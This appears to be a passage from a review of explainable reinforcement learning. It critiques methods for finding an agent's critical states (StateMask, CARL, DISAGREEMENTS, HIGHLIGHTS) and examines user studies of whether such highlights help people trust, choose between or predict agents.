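### Learning which actions can be random

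Cheng and colleagues turn the altered-action test into a way of finding critical states. Their method, StateMask, trains a second network, the mask, which decides at every step whether the agent keeps its own action or has to take a different one at random. The mask learns to randomise many steps without changing the total reward:

$$\min \left| J(\pi_{\text{mask}}) - J(\pi) \right| \quad \text{with at least a share } c \text{ of the steps randomised}$$

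Without the condition on *c*, the mask could leave every action unchanged. The importance of a state is the probability that the trained mask leaves the agent's action unchanged there. In Pong, importance is highest when the ball is coming towards the agent and lowest when it is flying away.

The mask learns from rewards earned in the simulator, so it doesn't need access to the agent's network or action values, and errors in those values don't affect it. Cheng and colleagues argue that value functions are poor guides to importance because they are used to train the policy and tend to give neighbouring states similar values, which makes the states hard to rank. Training the mask takes many runs with random actions, which would be impractical with a real car, so the method requires a good simulator.

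The mask also changes many actions in the same run, whereas an action value assumes that the agent deviates from its policy only once. Suppose two successive exits lead into town equally quickly. The action values at the first exit are about equal, because the car can still take the second. But a mask that overrode the car at both exits would make it miss the town, so the mask has to leave the car in control at one of them. Since either exit works, two training runs could highlight different ones.

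Cheng and colleagues also point out that the effects of important states can cancel out if some raise the reward and others lower it. If the car handles one exit correctly but misses another because of its swapped values, forcing the opposite choice at both adds fifteen minutes at the first and saves fifteen at the second. The total time doesn't change, so the mask may treat both exits as unimportant.

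The mask can still find a mistake that nothing cancels out, because its objective penalises gains in reward as well as losses. Cheng and colleagues found that a mask that simply maximises the reward had lower fidelity than this one for poorly trained agents. This is probably because the maximising mask overrides the agent wherever a random action would do better, and then marks those mistakes as unimportant. *RICE* (2024) later simplified the mask's training by giving it a bonus for each randomised step, and reports fidelity similar to StateMask's with much more efficient training.

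Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games. With the mask in place, the agents' total reward changed by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most, so the randomised steps really did matter little. In the test with continuous stretches, they ranked the steps of 500 runs per agent and altered between 10% and 40% of each run. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game. They also attacked the agents in the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest, with these changes in win rate, in percentage points:

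| Game | EDGE | State value | Best minus average action value | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (two simulated bodies, one blocking the other) | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II (a strategy game) | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

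StateMask ranks first in every row, though its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 is smaller than its own standard deviation across repeated experiments. The fidelity test also partly favours StateMask, which learns which steps can be random, because the test then randomises the others. StateMask is therefore good at finding steps where random actions do harm, but the ranking may not hold for other kinds of change, such as replacing an action with a deliberately chosen alternative.

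The results are weaker evidence about HIGHLIGHTS than they seem, because the table has no column for best minus worst, the score that HIGHLIGHTS uses. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues as the source of the "state value" method, which ranks states by how much reward the agent expects from them, but neither paper uses that score. A Pong agent that is winning comfortably has a high state value even when the ball is far away, so the change of −0.4 is unsurprising. The score of Huang and colleagues is much closer to the next column, best minus average, which did far better in Pong. The table also has no column for random steps.

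Cheng and colleagues also used the rankings to repair agents, by resuming training from the start of the most critical stretch. StateMask led to the largest gains in win rate, but these were only 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games with detailed results, perhaps because the states that most affect the outcome are not always the ones where the agent has most to learn.

Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people, about 80% of whom already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning, to compare the methods on videos of another game, Kick-And-Defend. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, and 71% preferred StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. The researchers conclude that StateMask helps users understand an agent better. But participants didn't have to predict anything or choose between agents, so the study measured only whether the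 highlights looked right to them. The researchers also note that showing critical states may not be the best way to inform people, and they hope to convert the states into strategies that people can understand.

### Replaying a run with one action forbidden

Clifford and colleagues applied a similar test to whole runs. They ranked runs with their goal-weighted score and, from the top few, chose the one with the best outcome. At each state in that run, they made the agent take a different action from the one it had taken, then let it follow its policy from there. This gives one alternative run for every step of the original.

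Every alternative to the run chosen with the goal-weighted score did worse, taking longer to reach the goal in Acrobot and earning less reward in LunarLander. Some alternatives to the run chosen with the plain value gap, however, were better than the original. Clifford and colleagues take these results as evidence that their score finds optimal runs, so that one can correctly explain such a run by saying that any other choice would have been worse.

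The test is not very demanding, however. The runs came from all stages of training, when the agent was often still weak, and the final selection by outcome favours a run that is hard to improve. The plain gap's top runs in LunarLander had all run out of time, so they were probably easy to improve on. The comparison also used only one run per score in each game. Another score multiplies the gap by how many standard deviations the chosen action's value lies above the average. It would have been a stronger comparison than the plain gap, since its top LunarLander runs had an average reward of 188, close to the 207 for the goal-weighted score.

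The comparison also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring *states* are critical. The alternative runs could be used to check this, because they show how much reward the agent loses after deviating in each state. If the score identifies critical states, the losses should be largest in the highest-scoring ones. Clifford and colleagues report only whether the alternatives are better or worse than the original run. Generating alternatives from only a few critical states, as they suggest for future work, would give users less to look at.

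### Critical steps in training language models

Researchers who train language models as agents use the same idea to decide which steps to train on. They measure whether the model then performs better or learns faster. Neither gain implies that seeing the critical steps helps a person understand the model.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, an agent must find where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr graduated. It searches for her husband, reads that he is the political theorist John Dunn, searches for his education, opens his Wikipedia page and answers "King's College, Cambridge". A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt such a question several times and compares each result with the group's average. It gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a decisive search query gets no more credit than a routine summary.

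CARL, the method of Shen and colleagues, arranges the attempts in a tree. It branches more often at states with high entropy, their substitute for criticality, and credits each action with the change in expected reward:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{state after the action}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{state before it}]$$

If 50% of the attempts from a state lead to a correct answer, but 80% of those that continue with a particular search query do, the query gets a credit of 0.3. If CARL has tried only one action in a state, it treats the state as uncritical and leaves the action out of training. CARL achieved higher accuracy than GRPO while training on 72% fewer actions. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that more than half of the states hardly affect the reward. But CARL also changes how the model explores and how it receives credit, so we can't tell from a comparison with GRPO alone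 how much of the gain comes from choosing critical states.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training critical and less critical steps separately. Besides the task with a missing tool, they studied one in which the tool is available but the user supplies necessary information only in the next turn, so the typical mistake is to act too soon. Their measure, the variation in reward due to the model's own action, was 0.036 for the response before the information arrived and zero for the response after it. Training the earlier response raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, and training the later one raised it to 44.5%. The difference is small, and they treat the result only as an indication of direction. In the missing-tool task, training the later response had helped and training the earlier one had done harm, so no fixed rule about which response to train would have been best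 in both tasks.

Chen and colleagues consider a step critical only if the model could still do better there. Their selection therefore leaves out steps that the model already handles perfectly, however much depends on them. Those steps are no use for training, but their absence would be a serious gap for a user, who may want to see them before relying on the model.

Asking a language model to point out the critical states would be much simpler than measuring them. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tried this in a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The agent, itself a language model, had to fetch the key, then open the door. Because the corridor is small, the researchers could calculate exactly how much the agent's policy needed to change in each state. It needed to change most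 in two states. One was where the agent picks up the key. The other came earlier, when the agent should have been walking towards the key, and was critical only because this agent's policy was flawed there.

The researchers showed a language model 1,000 runs and asked it to name the critical state in each. It picked out the moment with the key but missed the earlier critical state. They explain that recognising the earlier state requires knowing the agent's policy, which the model overlooked even though it was in the prompt. Their own method found both states. They give a language model a record of what happened after a step, ask it for advice on that step, and add the advice to the agent's prompt. The method rates a state as more critical the more the advice changes the agent's probabilities.

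A person who knows the task but not the agent would probably name the key as well. A method can therefore do well on hand-labelled states, like those of Liu and colleagues, or on questions about intuition, like those of Cheng and colleagues, by finding what is obvious about the task. If it finds a weakness peculiar to the agent, these tests may even count that as an error. Replacing the agent's action in the earlier state with a step towards the key and measuring the return would reveal that weakness even if nobody expected it.

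## Experiments on judging an agent from its highlights

Changing an agent's actions in a simulator can show that a state matters, but not whether people learn anything from seeing it. To test this, researchers show people highlights and then ask when they would take control from the agent, which of two agents they would choose, what an agent was trying to do, or what it would do next. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and most agents played simple games.

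### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to different errors in a set of critical states. They recruited 72 people for six groups and used the game Pong. Instead of training a policy, they put together five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and showed each set to a different group. One set was correct. Another left out the situations in which the paddle has to move up at once to reach the ball (a false negative). Two sets included situations that aren't critical (false positives). In the last set, the paddle moved the wrong way in a critical state. The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins in 95% of cases.

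Participants then rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. People who had seen the wrong move gave significantly worse ratings on all three questions than people who had seen the correct set (p < 0.0001). False positives and false negatives did not significantly affect the ratings.

The researchers also showed participants six situations and asked whether they would take control in each. Participants tended to intervene in the two situations they had agreed beforehand were critical. Those who had seen the wrong move intervened more often than the group with the correct set in one of the two critical situations (p = 0.05) and in a situation with much less at stake (p < 0.01). The groups that had seen false positives or false negatives also tended to intervene more, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of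 the participants who had seen the correct set still took control in a critical situation, although they had just seen the paddle handle similar balls.

The weak response to false negatives is a problem because the method relies on users to notice what is missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that, because Pong is simple, people assumed the policy could reach the other balls too. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a real effect. If 6 of 12 people took control in one group and 9 of 12 in another, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.4.

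Their main experiment used two trained policies that steer a car past slower traffic on a motorway. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, A about once in 700 time steps and B about once in 640, and some of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. However, B failed in a few simple situations that A had learned to handle. Each of the 60 participants judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states of each policy, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw what each policy did in random states.

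People who had seen the critical states tended to rate A above B, but the difference in trust was not significant. They agreed significantly more with A's critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). Two of the critical states shown for B were false positives, so people seem to have noticed that something was wrong without trusting B much less.

Their answers about taking control differed more clearly between the policies. Participants rated how likely they were to intervene in various situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to intervene with B than with A (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish between the policies in this way. The p-value is probably too small, though, because the test's degrees of freedom suggest that it treated all 840 answers (60 people, two policies and seven situations) as separate observations.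 It accounted for some people intervening more than others, but not for some people distinguishing between the policies more than others.

### Less intervention and the risk of overtrust

Across the seven critical situations, the group that saw critical states also left *both* policies in control more often than the other groups did. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since they want critical states to build trust as well as calibrate it.

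For policy A, the change may well be an improvement, because a passenger who grabs the wheel from a car that is coping adds risk. The effect for policy B is harder to judge, because B fails in at least two of the seven situations. If seeing the critical states made people less likely to intervene in all seven, their decisions got better where B copes and worse where it fails. Even if B copes in the other five, the two worse decisions could matter more, because a missed takeover can end in a crash, while an unnecessary one usually does little harm.

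The published analysis combines the seven situations, so it cannot show whether people trusted B too much. A better test would compare how often people take control where B fails with how often they do so where it performs well. Well-informed users would take control much more often where B fails, whatever their average rate. Users who had only become more relaxed would take control less often in both cases.

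Critical states may lead users to overtrust an agent somewhat. They come from the policy's own action values, so they show dangers that those values reflect and that the policy can usually handle. A user who watches ten such situations go well may conclude that the car is competent in general. Huang and colleagues' method depends on her drawing a narrower conclusion and taking over in critical situations unlike the ones she saw. In Pong, people who saw an incomplete set of critical states did not clearly do this.

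The participants also only said what they would do, without controlling a car or risking anything. People may act differently when taking over requires effort or a mistake has consequences.

### Choosing the better of two agents

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched clips of two agents with the score hidden, chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each participant compared every pair of agents with every kind of summary.

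In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, or the first clips from the agent's play, which are what someone would see by watching until time ran out. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The paper reports p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.008.

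The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too similar for any summary to distinguish, while the best and worst were so different that random clips were enough. The first clips were especially misleading for the best and worst agents. The best agent apparently took more risks at the start, and some participants expected those risks to end its game early. Watching an agent briefly can therefore give a worse impression of it than watching random moments.

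In the second experiment, 48 people compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (the version that removes similar clips) and random clips. Both kinds of highlights led to more correct choices than random clips, with odds ratios of 3.1 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time the advantage held for all three pairs of agents. Removing similar clips made a significant difference only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where it multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2 (p = 0.007).

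Participants' comments suggest why. Many who chose correctly between the two weaker agents mentioned that a ghost had caught the 200-game agent in one of its clips, or that the 400-game agent had eaten ghosts. A varied summary is more likely to include such events. But an agent that scores 2,732 points on average also gets caught, and a different run of the algorithm might have shown it being caught instead. The experiment shows that these particular summaries helped, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm reliably produces helpful ones.

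Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, repeated the comparison with neural-network agents whose only input was the pixels of an Atari version of Pac-Man. They scored states by the gap between the best and second-best action values, because this version has nine joystick actions that often do the same thing. Their three agents also had different aims. One learned from the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received a large extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

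The 134 participants were split between four kinds of summary. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries made an average of 2.1 correct choices out of three, compared with 1.63 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 1.5, so people who saw random clips did little better than chance. Two other groups saw the same clips with extra markings. Between these groups, the advantage of highlights was smaller and not significant, at about 2.1 against 1.95 (p = 0.18).

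Huber and colleagues treat a correct choice as a sign of appropriate, or calibrated, trust. This is generous, because participants have to choose one of the two agents even if they trust neither, and the better agent may still be unsafe. Huang and colleagues' question about taking control comes closer to measuring calibrated trust, since a participant can reject both policies in one situation and accept both in another.

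### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries are an awkward way to compare two agents. The highlights may look alike even if the agents behave differently in situations that aren't shown. If the highlights show different situations, the viewer doesn't know what each agent would have done in the other's situations.

In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir therefore propose a method called DISAGREEMENTS, which builds one summary for two agents:

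1. Let one agent, the leader, play. At every step, ask the other agent what it would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, let the other agent play on from that state for a fixed number of steps and record where it ends up.
3. Return the other agent to the state where they disagreed, and continue with the leader's game.
4. Repeat the whole process with the roles reversed, because each agent leads the game into different situations.
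5. Show the most important disagreements, with both agents on the same screen.

To rank the disagreements, the method first puts each agent's action values on a scale from 0 to 1, since agents with different rewards may use very different units. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the sum of the two agents' ratings of it. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the states that the agents have reached after *h* steps:

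$$I = \left|V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{other}})\right|$$

Suppose one agent would overtake a lorry on the left and another on the right. If both cars are soon back in the same lane ahead of the lorry, the importance is zero, even if each agent rated the other's choice as much worse than its own. If one car is still stuck behind the lorry, and both agents rate that position at 0.3 and the position ahead at 0.8, the importance is (0.8 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.

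The formula works less well when the agents have different goals. Suppose a fast car rates the position ahead of the lorry at 0.8 and the one behind it at 0.3, while a cautious car rates them at 0.3 and 0.8. Each position totals 1.1, so the importance is again zero, although a passenger choosing between the two cars would want to see this disagreement. The method also leaves out mistakes that both agents make, since they don't disagree about them.

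The researchers tested the method with 74 people and three Frogger agents. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that could see cars only up close averaged 55,000, and a less-trained agent averaged 50,000. About half of the participants saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries and the rest saw disagreements. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. The difference was very clear for the two pairs that included the expert (p < 0.0001 for both) and smaller for the other pair (p = 0.018).

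With HIGHLIGHTS, people had trouble recognising the expert. They described it as indecisive, which the researchers trace to the frog jumping back and forth between logs, probably in a single clip. The same behaviour might look sensible compared with a weaker agent's in the same situation.

In a second experiment, 45 people compared cars that had learned to drive with different priorities, such as keeping a distance from other vehicles or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and said which car showed a particular trait more strongly. The method had no consistent advantage. It did better for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair it did worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Most participants found the two kinds of summary equally useful. The method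 may have helped less here than in Frogger, where all the agents had the same goal, a high score, partly because opposite preferences cancel out in the formula.

DISAGREEMENTS selects different states than HIGHLIGHTS does, and it also shows both agents in the same situation. The Frogger experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from the choice of states. Showing two agents side by side in randomly chosen states might have helped almost as much.

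*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a similar experiment. A participant watches an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrects the moves she disagrees with. The system then picks a new policy from a set of trained ones, based on how well each matches her corrections. The new policy may be better or worse than the old one, and she decides whether to accept it. She is in effect choosing between two agents, but she has a personal stake in one of them.

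One group received only a notice that the policy had changed. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side on the grid where the participant had given corrections, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. Since all three of these groups saw both policies, comparing the groups isolates the effect of the choice of grid. Seeing the grid with the largest difference significantly improved participants' ability to tell whether an update had helped. Solomon and colleagues report that this grid was particularly useful when the new policy was worse, because people tend to assume that their feedback has improved the agent.

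This result suggests that selection matters even when the display is the same. But the researchers didn't test critical states. They selected whole grids by the true difference in score, which requires a reward function that everyone accepts. The grid with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If a new policy is slightly better on 17 grids and much worse on one, the participant will see the one where it is worse. Whether she should then reject the policy depends on how much that grid matters to her.

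### Confidence and accuracy

A summary that leads to better choices is less useful if people can't tell when they have seen enough to choose. Amir and Amir asked participants to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7, and the ratings did not correspond to their accuracy.

In the first experiment, highlights improved accuracy over random clips only for the pair of 400-game and 2,000-game agents, and did not affect confidence for that pair. Confidence differed for the other two pairs, where accuracy did not differ significantly. People were more confident with highlights for one of these pairs and with random clips for the other. (The paper labels both as the easiest pair, so one label must be a mistake.) In the second experiment, people were significantly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Compared with HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised both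 accuracy and confidence for the hardest pair, but only confidence for the easiest.

In the later Frogger study of *I Don't Think So*, people who saw disagreements were far more accurate than people who saw highlights, but the groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction. Huber and colleagues tested whether participants were more confident when they were right. Their four groups differed little on this measure, though highlights without markings had a slight advantage.

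Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. This fits the results from Pong, where a missing critical state hardly affected trust. It also means that a passenger can't rely on how certain she feels to decide whether to watch more clips. Amir and Amir recommend giving people more information about the summaries and more ways to explore the agent's behaviour, but their experiments did not test whether this would make people's confidence match their accuracy.

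The same data suggest that asking people how they feel about summaries is a poor way to evaluate them. Measuring only participants' confidence would have shown no benefit from disagreements in Frogger and no difference between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips in the second Pac-Man experiment. Preferences were a somewhat better guide, since participants generally found highlights more helpful than random clips, but in the first experiment this difference was significant only for the best agent.

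### Describing what an agent is trying to do

Choosing the better player doesn't require much understanding of how it plays. Huber and colleagues therefore also asked participants to describe each agent's strategy and to pick up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that were most important to it. The researchers scored the selections with a key that two of them had written before the study. For the agent whose only goal was power pills, for example, participants gained a point for choosing the power pill or Pac-Man and lost one for choosing anything else.

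Highlights helped more with this task than with the choice between agents. The average total for the three agents was 2.5 with highlights and 1.5 with random clips (p = 0.008). People who saw highlights were also more satisfied with the clips. One reason is that a Pac-Man agent spends much of its time eating ordinary pellets whatever its goals are, so random clips of different agents tend to look the same. A clip of an agent near a power pill or a ghost shows its goals more clearly.

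The two other groups saw the clips with saliency maps. These are overlays, here in green, that mark the parts of the picture that contributed most to the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues expected the maps to help with both tasks, and especially with describing the strategy, but they found no significant improvement in either:

| Summary | Correct choices between agents (out of 3) | Score for picking the important objects |
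|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Highlights | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Highlights with saliency maps | 2.13 | 2.55 |

The maps may have helped people who saw random clips choose between agents (p = 0.062). People who saw highlights with maps also wrote slightly better descriptions of the strategies than people who saw highlights alone (p = 0.088), and more often mentioned that the agent attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man. These p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction, so they are weaker evidence than the same values from two-sided tests.

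Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. Some found them hard to see in a moving picture, and others didn't know what to make of them. In pilot studies, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention over the whole board, and people thought it was good because it seemed to be taking more into account. An accurate map of what influences a decision can therefore mislead someone who doesn't know how to interpret it.

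Choosing better moments helped people more than adding detail to each moment, which is useful evidence for the argument about explaining less. In the object task, adding detail to badly chosen moments had no measurable benefit. However, the result covers only one kind of detail, a green overlay, and participants might have got more from a sentence.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Lage and colleagues asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine situations that weren't in its summary. They tested only the summaries they had designed for imitation and for inferring rewards, not critical states. One task was the grid of coloured squares. The other was HIV treatment, for which they invented names for the disease and drugs so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

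In the medical task, 78% of participants said that they looked for similar cases, and only one described working out what the treatment was for. Participants predicted 45% of the actions correctly with the summary designed for imitation and 33% with the other summary (p < 0.001), where guessing would give 25%.

On the grid, 27% of participants described reasoning about rewards, such as noticing that the agent always headed for blue squares. Another 15% described imitation, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify. The two summaries worked about equally well, with 38% and 37% correct against 20% for guessing. The gap between ways of reasoning was larger. Participants who described reasoning about rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. The researchers didn't assign people to a way of reasoning, so those who reasoned about rewards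 may also have been more attentive or able.

The summaries were designed for simulated users, who got between 67% and 100% of the predictions right. People did much worse on the same predictions. Some of them used information that the simulated users did not have. On the grid, for example, a few thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colours. So even if an algorithm chooses the best possible examples for an assumed kind of reasoning, most people may still be unable to predict the agent.

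*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) included critical states in a prediction test, as a baseline for its own method. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips, then predicted what the agent would do from a new starting room. One group saw random clips of the agent starting in the familiar room. Another saw clips containing the states where the policy's entropy was lowest, which is one of Huang and colleagues' definitions of a critical state. A third saw clips that began after an exploratory policy had steered the agent to places all over the grid.

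In one task, participants saw the agent in the new room and chose the correct continuation from three videos. In another, they predicted whether the agent would reach the goal.

| Clips | Chose the correct continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Diverse starting points | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

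Participants who saw random clips or critical states chose the correct continuation less often than the 33% expected from guessing, so both kinds of highlights misled them. They had seen only successes and expected more of them, which probably led them to choose a wrong video that showed an agent that always succeeds. Some said, or seemed to assume, that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Critical states could not correct this belief, because they came from the same successful runs.

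People who saw clips from diverse starting points did significantly better, but only because the other groups did so badly. Even people who had watched the agent fail in the new room scored only slightly above chance. When asked whether the agent would succeed or fail, the three groups did not differ significantly. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions were spread evenly across the rooms, someone who always answered "failure" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

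This isn't a fair test of critical states in general. Each group had only ten people, and the agent wasn't trained with the method that Huang and colleagues chose to make low entropy meaningful. But a better score would not have fixed the main problem, because no ranking of the states in one room can show what happens in another.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked for different decisions and compared the highlights with different alternatives.

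| Experiment | People | Decision | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Pong | 72 | Whether to trust the policy and take control | Sets with and without errors | Only a wrong action clearly lowered trust |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 60 | Whether to trust the policy and take control | One minute of driving, random states | Critical states separated the policies in takeovers but not in trust ratings |
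| Amir and Amir, first experiment | 40 | Which agent is better | First clips, random clips | Highlights better |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment | 48 | Which agent is better | Random clips, highlights without a diversity rule | Highlights better, and diversity helped with the hardest pair |
| Huber and colleagues | 134 | Which agent is better, and what it is trying to do | Random clips, with and without saliency maps | Highlights better, with no clear gain from the maps |
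| *I Don't Think So*, Frogger | 74 | Which agent is better | Disagreements | Highlights worse |
| Frost and colleagues | 30 and 57 | What the agent will do in a new room | Random clips, diverse starting points | Critical states misleading in one task, no different in the other |

Highlights will look more effective in studies that compare them only with a weak baseline. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, the odds ratio in favour of HIGHLIGHTS was about five times as large against the first clips as against random ones, with the same people and agents.

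HIGHLIGHTS did well in Pac-Man and badly in Frogger, and the gaps between the agents' scores don't explain the difference. The best Frogger agent scored more than twice as much as the worst, while the best Pac-Man agent scored only about 1.7 times as much as the worst. The difference probably depends on whether viewers can recognise skill in the clips. An agent that lures ghosts towards a power pill and then eats them is obviously playing well, but a frog that changes direction on a log may be waiting for the right moment or may be lost. The Frogger clips were also shorter, at 10 states each against 40 in Amir and Amir's experiments, so viewers had less chance to see how a puzzling move turned out. In a preliminary study, however, the researchers who developed the disagreement method found HIGHLIGHTS useful for Frogger agents whose skills differed substantially.

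Huang and colleagues found critical states more useful than random ones, but Frost and colleagues did not find this in either task. The driving experiment tested people on ordinary motorway traffic, much like the situations the policies had been running in, whereas Frost and colleagues deliberately tested people on a room that the agent had not visited in the clips. Highlights seem more likely to help someone who will use an agent in familiar conditions than someone who wants to know how it copes with new ones, such as how a car drives in snow when the highlights show only sunny motorways.

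The designs also differ in how well they can detect an effect. Amir and Amir's 40 participants each used every kind of summary. Small differences are easier to find this way, because each person serves as her own control and the group produced 360 choices. But someone who learns from the highlights what a good Pac-Man agent looks like can apply that knowledge to the random clips, which would make the highlights look less useful than they are. Huber and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one kind of summary, which left them with smaller groups of about 33.

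More participants would not remove all of the uncertainty, because each experiment used only two or three agents and usually one set of highlights for each. Hundreds of people could watch the same five clips and agree on the better agent because one clip happened to show the other being eaten. A single clip can also have the opposite effect, as the expert frog on the log and the car that happened to stay in the right-hand lane show. To measure a selection method's reliability, researchers would have to generate many summaries of many agents and show each one to a few people. Huber and colleagues partly did this for their baseline, using ten sets of random clips so that an unusually good or bad set would not decide the result.

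## Experiments comparing highlights with explaining every action

Most experiments on highlights compare them with another short selection, such as random clips. These experiments can show which states are worth including, but not whether showing a few states is better than showing all of them. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng) compares those two options. In its experiment, 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged explanations of a robot's route, some of which covered every move and some only the moves at critical squares.

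### Seven explanations of the same route

Participants saw three maps of 10 by 10 squares, each with an optimal route from start to finish, and seven explanations of each route. The paper illustrates the seven types of explanation on a smaller map of 25 squares, where the robot passes through squares 5, 10, 11, 12, 7, 8 and 3, four of which are critical.

| Explanation | Example | Words in the example |
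|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One move, no reason | "We move east at grid 10." | 6 |
| One move, with responsibility | The same, "because it leads to the shortest route" | 13 |
| One move, with constrictiveness | The same, "because it leads to the most flexible future route" | 15 |
| Whole route, no reasons | "First, we move south at grid 5", and so on for all seven moves | 49 |
| Critical squares only, no reasons | "First, we move south at critical grid 5", three more such sentences, and a statement that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes | 39 |
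| Critical squares only, with reasons | The same, with distance as the reason at all four squares and flexibility as a further reason at two | 75 |

For each explanation, participants rated how well they understood it and how much they trusted its information to be correct, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They also chose their favourite from several groups of explanations. A timer measured how long they took from opening the page to answering all its questions.

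### Participants preferred the whole route

Participants rated their understanding and trust lower when the explanation covered only the critical squares than when it described the whole route. They spent less time on the critical-squares explanation but liked it less. Each person made one choice per map, for a total of 300. They chose the whole route 173 times (57.7%), the critical squares 79 times (26.3%), and some other option 48 times. Even if every person had chosen the same way on all three maps, leaving effectively 100 choices, a gap this large between the whole route and the critical squares would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

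Giving a reason for a move worked better than leaving moves out. For a single move, the reason about distance raised ratings of both understanding and trust above those for the bare statement. The reason about flexibility raised understanding but hardly affected trust, which the researchers suggest may be because flexibility has less to do with reaching the destination. Participants preferred the reason about distance to the bare statement by 46% to 38%, and the reason about flexibility by 48% to 32%. The gap for distance could easily be due to chance (a simple test on the two shares gives p of about 0.13), so participants did not clearly prefer the reason they trusted more.

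The researchers expected the explanation combining critical squares with reasons to do best. It took less time than the description of the whole route and got a higher average trust rating than a plain explanation, but it did not improve understanding as predicted. When participants chose between this explanation and three that each used only one of its parts, it got 28.7% of the choices. Constrictiveness got 27%, critical squares without reasons 23.7% and responsibility 20.7%. These shares are not clearly different from the roughly 25% each would have got if people had chosen at random.

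The study didn't test an explanation that gave a reason for every move on the route, so we can't tell whether people who get reasons still want the uncritical moves too. Comparing the whole route with the critical squares isolates the effect of selecting moves only for explanations without reasons, which offered readers the least. A reader learned that grid 10 was critical but not what would go wrong there.

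### Why a complete list may have seemed better

The highest understanding rating meant that a participant fully understood *the explanation*. A list of moves such as "move east at grid 10" is easy to understand, even for someone who doesn't know why the robot goes that way. The word "critical" is harder to understand. The researchers drew the squares off the route in grey to indicate that all positions and moves on the map were equally valuable, and a participant who remembered this may have wondered how some squares could be critical.

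The trust rating has a similar problem, because it measured trust in the explanation's correctness and not in the robot. The map showed the chosen route in blue, so participants could check every sentence of the complete list against it. They could not easily check that a square was critical or that all other decisions led to equivalent routes. It was therefore reasonable to trust the complete list more, even though it told them nothing they couldn't see on the map. The researchers think the complete list seemed better supported because it appeared to contain more information, which they say it did not.

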